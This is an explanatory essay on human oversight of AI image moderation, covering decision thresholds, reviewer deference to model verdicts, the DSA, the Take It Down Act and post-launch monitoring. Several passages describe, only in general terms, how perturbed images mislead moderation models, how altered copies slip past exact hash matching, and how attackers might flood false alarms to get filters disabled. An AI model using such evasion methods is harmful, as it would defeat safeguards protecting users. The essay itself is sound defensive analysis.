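A platform has to choose which of its model's decisions take effect before a person checks them. The model can act alone when its mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, but a person should decide first when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Reports of intimate images need action within minutes and a human check soon afterwards, because delay also causes harm. EU and US law cover parts of this arrangement but barely address images altered to mislead a model.

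### Severity and reversibility

Severity is how much harm a wrong decision does, and reversibility is how fully and how quickly the platform can undo it. An operator has to consider severity and reversibility both for pictures it wrongly removes and for pictures it wrongly leaves up.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can the platform undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a graphic picture with a warning | Viewers tap once more | Yes | Model |
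| Show a post to fewer people | The poster loses an audience | Partly, because news goes stale | Model, with notice and a quick appeal |
| Hide a picture that someone reports as an intimate image of themselves | The poster loses some hours of visibility | Mostly | Software hides it at once, then a person checks |
| Reject such a report | The picture keeps spreading | No | Person |
| Close an account or contact the police | Lost income, contacts and reputation | Often only in part | Person |
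| Publicly label a witness's photograph fake | People dismiss a real event | Rarely | Person |

If a guard model gives a photograph of a bloodied footballer a high score for graphic violence, the platform can cover it with a warning that users can tap through, and no reviewer needs to check it first. The platform should still count warnings by account, because it can't tell from individual warnings that nearly all of a news outlet's war photographs are being covered, which is a problem.

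A person should review the case before a platform closes an account. Suppose the model labels a family's beach photograph as child sexual exploitation. The platform should hide the picture immediately, because leaving a real abuse image up would be very harmful, but keep the account open until a trained reviewer has looked. Meta has promised to keep people involved in appeals against bans and in reports to the police, but an appeal comes only after the ban has taken effect.

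Intimate images are different because waiting for a reviewer also does damage. Suppose a teacher reports a fake nude that is getting 20 views an hour. It may get 960 more views if the platform takes 48 hours to act, but only about three if software hides it within ten minutes. A reviewer can then check the report within a few hours and restore the picture if the report was false.

How sure should the platform be before hiding it? Let *p* be the probability that the report is valid, *L* the harm of an hour's wrongful exposure and *H* the harm of an hour's wrongful hiding. Hiding does less expected harm when

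*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, so *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If wrongly leaving a picture up is 20 times as bad as wrongly hiding it, the platform should hide any reported picture with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being what the report claims. The factor of 20 is a value judgement, and it won't suit every picture. Hiding a genuine photograph of a politician on the night before an election could do a lot of harm in an hour, and people may file false reports to cause that harm. A platform can have human reviewers check reports about public figures first, and stop automatically hiding pictures reported by people who have repeatedly filed false reports.

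The model shouldn't be allowed to reject a report. The picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and a perturbation may have kept the model from detecting the nudity.

A platform can reverse a removal only if it keeps the file. EFF quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing through automated removals. Where the law allows, platforms should keep removed pictures in restricted storage. This would also preserve the exact file an investigator needs to look for a perturbation.

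### Whether reviewers correct the model or defer to it

Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays while seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

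Those figures don't transfer directly to content review. An absurd label, such as "violent crime" on a picture of a van, should be easy to reject. Reviewers are more likely to defer to the model when the picture is ambiguous, such as a nude that might be art or a portrait that might be generated.

Moderators sometimes disagree with the software. Meta's automated systems flagged one video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. Two reviewers then judged it, and only one found a violation. Meta's policy experts decided that it broke no rule, and the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, agreed in 2024. One case can't show how often reviewers defer to the software, but it does show that a single reviewer's opinion is too unreliable to justify a serious penalty. It would be better to have two people judge the content separately.

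An operator can measure deference by mixing pictures with known answers into the ordinary queue and giving some of them a wrong verdict on purpose:

deference = (reviewers' error rate when shown a wrong verdict) − (their error rate on the same pictures with no verdict)

If reviewers get 8% of the pictures wrong without help and 30% wrong when the model misleads them, deferring to the model adds 22 percentage points to their error rate. The test cases used to measure this must not affect real users' accounts.

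Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to reduce deference to AI with 199 people choosing substitute ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when the suggestion simply appeared with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so an operator shouldn't choose a review screen by asking reviewers which they prefer.

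For content review, this suggests showing the picture and the rule first, recording the reviewer's answer, and only then revealing the model's verdict. If the reviewer and the model disagree, the case goes to a second reviewer. Reviewers need to see the picture itself rather than a caption, because if a perturbation has misled the VLM that wrote the caption, the reviewer will be misled too. A platform that wants to spare its staff distressing images can more safely show a blurred or black-and-white version, as long as the reviewer can reveal the original.

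Reviewers need enough time to judge each picture, and overruling the model should take no more effort than confirming its decision. A reviewer who has ten seconds per picture, and must write a justification only when disagreeing with the model, will learn to agree. Managers should score reviewers on cases with known answers rather than on agreement with the model. A reviewer who overrules the model also needs the power to restore the picture, cancel the penalty and clear the violation from the account's record.

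### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content. Five articles in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union are directly relevant to automated review.

| Article | What the company must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish, at least once a year, indicators of its automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, along with complaints and reversals | How to measure the error rate |
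| 16 | Tell people who report illegal content what it decided, and whether it used automation | How accurate the automation must be |
| 17 | Give affected users a clear and specific statement of reasons, including any use of automation | Whether to give the model's score or name the model |
| 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone | How closely staff must look at each complaint |
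| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified outside body if the user chooses one | The outcome, which isn't binding |

The duty to give reasons applies when a company deletes a post, shows it to fewer people, stops payments or suspends an account, so a company can't limit a picture's reach without telling its owner. The notice must arrive by the time the restriction starts and must include the facts the company relied on, the rule or law involved and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive bulk advertising, or where the company has no contact details for the user.

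A useful notice would identify the picture, quote the rule, and say that software had detected and judged the picture. A user who had posted a picture of a van could then see that the software had mislabelled it. Under Article 20, the platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the picture broke no rule. The user doesn't have to explain why the model failed, which matters because an ordinary user couldn't prove that somebody had perturbed a picture.

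None of these five articles requires human review before the initial removal or ban. At the complaint stage, Article 20 requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decisions. A company might argue that a reviewer who approves a model's recommendation in a few seconds meets this requirement, so measurements of how much reviewers defer to models are relevant to compliance as well as quality.

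People whose reports a platform rejects can use the same complaint system, so the teacher in the earlier example could challenge a decision to leave the fake nude up. Users pay little or nothing to go to the outside bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. That may be fast enough for a deleted holiday picture, but it is very slow for an intimate image or a closed business account.

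Published error rates are also less informative than the law's wording suggests, because a company can count as errors only the removals it later reversed. This misses mistakes that nobody complained about, as the figures for different languages showed. Articles 20 and 21 generally do not apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover, though small hosting companies must still give reasons.

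The DSA also requires companies to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. In March, Meta launched an AI support assistant that typically responds in under five seconds and can explain a removal or the options for appeal. The assistant may help someone with a simple question, but in the EU it can't be the only way to reach the company.

### The US 48-hour rule

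The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025) gives the full text. The person shown, or someone acting for them, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent and includes contact details. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In that time, it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

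The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, has enforced these duties since 19 May 2026. In its guidance to companies, the FTC puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. It advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, number each request and report the outcome to the requester. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the FTC wrote to at least 15 leading companies shortly before the deadline. It also warned 12 providers of "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no removal process. According to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), anyone who has waited 48 hours without a removal or a reply can complain through a dedicated website.

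For a platform, the two kinds of error now have very different costs. Leaving up an image after a valid request can bring a penalty. Removing a lawful image brings no liability under the Act if the platform acted in good faith on facts that made unlawful publication apparent. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 2% chance of being valid. Ignoring it has an expected cost of up to

0.02 × $53,088 ≈ $1,062

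which is far more than most single pictures are worth to the company. The real incentive is weaker, because the regulator won't pursue every case and the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply". But it still favours removing the image without looking closely. The removal section doesn't require platforms to notify the person who posted the image or to offer that person an appeal.

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images cause serious harm but calls the law a "weapon of mass censorship". Miers made this prediction before enforcement began, so it doesn't show how many lawful images platforms have removed. The signed statement should deter some false requests, and 48 hours is enough time for a person to look at a picture. Supporters in Congress were also trying to solve a real problem. Representative Frank Pallone said that victims struggled greatly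 to get such images removed and felt powerless as they spread.

A platform can reduce wrongful removals by hiding the image first and having a person check it within the rest of the 48 hours. It can also notify the poster and offer an appeal, although the Act requires neither. European users usually have those rights under the DSA.

The phrase "known identical copies" makes the Act less effective against someone who alters pictures. The Act doesn't define "identical", and software that relies on exact hash matches would miss an altered copy, so the victim might have to find it and report it again. Orrick notes that "reasonable efforts" is also unclear. The FTC encourages platforms to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, and to share the hashes with other companies through StopNCII.org or, for images of minors, a similar service.

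A perceptual hash is more useful here because it summarises a picture's broad appearance and changes only slightly when the picture does. The platform chooses how close a match must be. A loose setting catches more altered copies but may also flag a news report that shows the picture with the body blurred, so a person should check the less certain matches.

### Labelling, UK law and image descriptions

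Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, and it requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt from the marking duty. The text adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date, though later amendments may give companies with older systems more time.

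The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. Platforms must also let users complain about wrongful removals, including some caused by software that looks for illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. As passed, the Act set no general 48-hour removal deadline like the American one, but operators should check for later changes, particularly on intimate images.

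For automatic image descriptions, the main duties come from accessibility law and usually fall on whoever runs the website or service. The European Accessibility Act, for example, requires online shops and other covered services to provide an alternative to non-text content, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for VLM-written descriptions. A shop that publishes a wrong medicine dose as alt text has hardly provided an alternative to the picture. However, the law contains no test that a blind customer or regulator could use to judge the software in advance.

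### Where the law leaves out altered images

These laws don't clearly cover perturbed images. The DSA's rules on reasons, complaints and error rates don't mention them, and a platform could calculate its published error rate entirely from ordinary uploads. The DSA separately requires the largest platforms to consider how intentional manipulation of their services affects certain risks. That wording is broad enough to include perturbations, but it doesn't specify a test.

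Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly requires developers of "high-risk" systems to address adversarial examples where appropriate. But the list of high-risk uses adopted in 2024 didn't include ordinary content moderation or checking whether a news photograph is real.

Chatbots' verdicts on whether images are real also fall largely outside the moderation rules. If Grok replies to a stranger that a witness's photograph is fake, the platform hasn't restricted the photograph, so the photographer has no decision to appeal under Article 20. Defamation or consumer law might sometimes help, but not quickly. Operators can fill this gap by letting people dispute verdicts about their own pictures and by correcting the public replies.

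### EFF, the Oversight Board and the argument about scale

In July 2026, York and McSherry published EFF's eight recommendations on automated moderation, six for companies and two for lawmakers. They want companies to:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias, especially in poorly served languages and conflict zones
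- let users appeal, add context and get a prompt decision from a human moderator
- assess the effects on human rights and publish the results
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards

In their view, lawmakers should avoid laws that require automated moderation, even indirectly, and shouldn't dictate platforms' design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

EFF's appeal standard is stricter than the DSA's because a human moderator would make the decision instead of only supervising it. The advice to lawmakers conflicts with the likely effect of the Take It Down Act. The law doesn't explicitly require software, but a very large platform can hardly search for copies within 48 hours without it.

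Platforms argue that people can't review everything, and the arithmetic supports them. Take the invented platform with 10 million images a day, whose model flags 109,400 of them. If a reviewer spends a minute on each picture and works seven hours a day, the platform needs

10,000,000 / 420 ≈ 23,800 reviewers to check every image

109,400 / 420 ≈ 260 reviewers to check every flag

At this scale, people therefore cannot check every upload, but they could check every flag before it leads to a serious penalty. Only some flags could lead to a closed account, so checking only those would take far fewer than 260 people.

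Meta also says that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. EFF accepts that the main benefit of automation is sparing moderators disturbing material, but notes that the people who help train the models face a similar problem. Filtering can even increase the share of disturbing material in what reviewers see. On the invented platform, 260 reviewers would share 9,500 violating pictures a day, or about 37 each. If the model alone removed the 80% it was surest about, each reviewer would see seven or eight. The platform would still need to check a random sample of those removals, but most of the worst pictures would never reach a person.

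Meta also wants AI to take on areas where adversaries keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams, but this example is less convincing. Software can respond to a new tactic faster than a company can retrain its reviewers, and it can use signals they might miss, such as login locations. But adversaries are also the people most likely to learn what misleads the model. A company that automates these areas should have skilled people attack the system regularly.

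The Oversight Board is cautiously favourable towards language models in moderation. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published in March, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less harm to reviewers. They also warned that models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that a failure in a fast-moving crisis could be disastrous. They asked Meta for regular audits based on actual performance, independent oversight and publication of its test results, including those from attempts to break the system.

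Several of the Board's later interventions concern cases where delay or a wrong penalty does most harm. Its first ruling on permanent account bans, in June, called for a fair appeals process and clear information (MLex, *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says*, 2026). Later that month, it suggested ways to make reporting sexualised deepfakes easier and more effective for ordinary people (Moon, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, 2026). In September, it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritise AI content when users report it (Bell, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, 2026). This would be difficult if Meta relied on a model to decide which reported pictures were AI-generated, because fakes misclassified as real would stay in the slow queue. Users could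 state that a picture is fake when they report it, and the platform could use that to set the priority.

On 1 October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a larger study that will lead to guidance for all companies. The Board asked the public for advice on when to send cases to people, how to handle appeals, how to test the models and how they perform on images, video and audio. It also has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which should let it see things that can't be seen in Meta's published averages. Because the access is confidential, outsiders may not be able to check the Board's conclusions unless Meta also releases some of the data.

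Audits of model suppliers matter too. According to *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the European non-profit law centre ECNL, most platforms use ready-made language models, so a few models influence public debate on many sites. ECNL adds that training data often underrepresents protest and dissident speech. If one platform wrongly removes a user's protest picture, another may therefore do the same.

### Monitoring after launch

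A model that passed its tests can get worse when its supplier updates it, when users post different kinds of pictures or when someone discovers a perturbation that fools it. Random checks of passed images can reveal the decline, but misses are so rare that purely random sampling is inefficient. On the invented platform, the model passes about 9.9 million images a day, including 500 that violate the rules. Staff who checked 10,000 passed images a day at random would find one violation every two days on average.

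They can find more by sampling some groups of images more heavily. Suppose 100,000 passed images scored just below the threshold and 300 of the 500 misses are among them. A check of 5,000 from that group would find about 15. To estimate the total, the auditor scales up the result for each group and adds them together:

estimated misses = sum over groups of [ images in the group × (misses found / images checked) ]

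Here the first group gives 100,000 × (15 / 5,000) = 300. This works well for ordinary mistakes, but a successful perturbation may push a harmful image's score close to zero, far from the threshold. The other half of the checks should therefore cover low-scoring images, with extra attention to those that users reported or that a second model with an unrelated encoder classified differently.

Audits need people who understand the pictures and any words in them. York and McSherry cite a leaked Meta finding that its terrorism-detection algorithms had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. They also cite a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili because companies had hired too few speakers of those languages. An auditor who relies on the same poor labels will wrongly conclude that the model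 works well.

The platform should publish the number of decisions, complaints and reversals on appeal by language, region, rule and type of account. It should also check removals that nobody appealed, since some groups complain less than others. Blind users need an accessible way to report suspected errors in image descriptions, and a sighted person has to check the description against the picture.

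Researchers need a reporting channel that a person monitors. Without one, disclosures can go unanswered, as happened when Zhang and colleagues reported their attacks to xAI. The channel should accept original files without recompressing them. The company should confirm receipt within a few days, protect good-faith testers from account bans and agree with researchers on a publication date. It should take reports of false alarms as seriously as reports of missed harm.

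An operator should decide before launch what would make it stop the model from acting alone. Suppose 9% of removals are normally wrong and staff check 400 removals a day. They would expect 36 mistakes, with a typical daily variation of

√(400 × 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 5.7

An alarm set three times that far above the average would go off at 54 mistakes. If the true rate rose to 15%, the alarm would go off on about four days in five. The same platform might use these conditions:

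| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals reach the alarm level | Stop automatic removals under the affected rule and send its flags to people |
| Altered copies of one reported picture keep getting through | Loosen the matching for that picture and have people check the results |
| A researcher demonstrates a perturbation that works on the live system | Suspend automatic penalties for the affected rule until a fix passes the same test |
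| Checks of hidden pictures take longer than promised | Move reviewers from less urgent work and tell the people affected |
| The supplier changes the model or its image encoder | Return to the previous version until the launch tests have been repeated |

When a platform switches off a model, it should usually remove the model's power to act but let it keep sorting pictures for reviewers. Turning the filter off completely would let harmful images through, which an attacker might try to bring about by causing thousands of false alarms. The platform also needs enough trained reviewers to take over at short notice, so it should practise the switch before an emergency and measure how quickly the queue grows.
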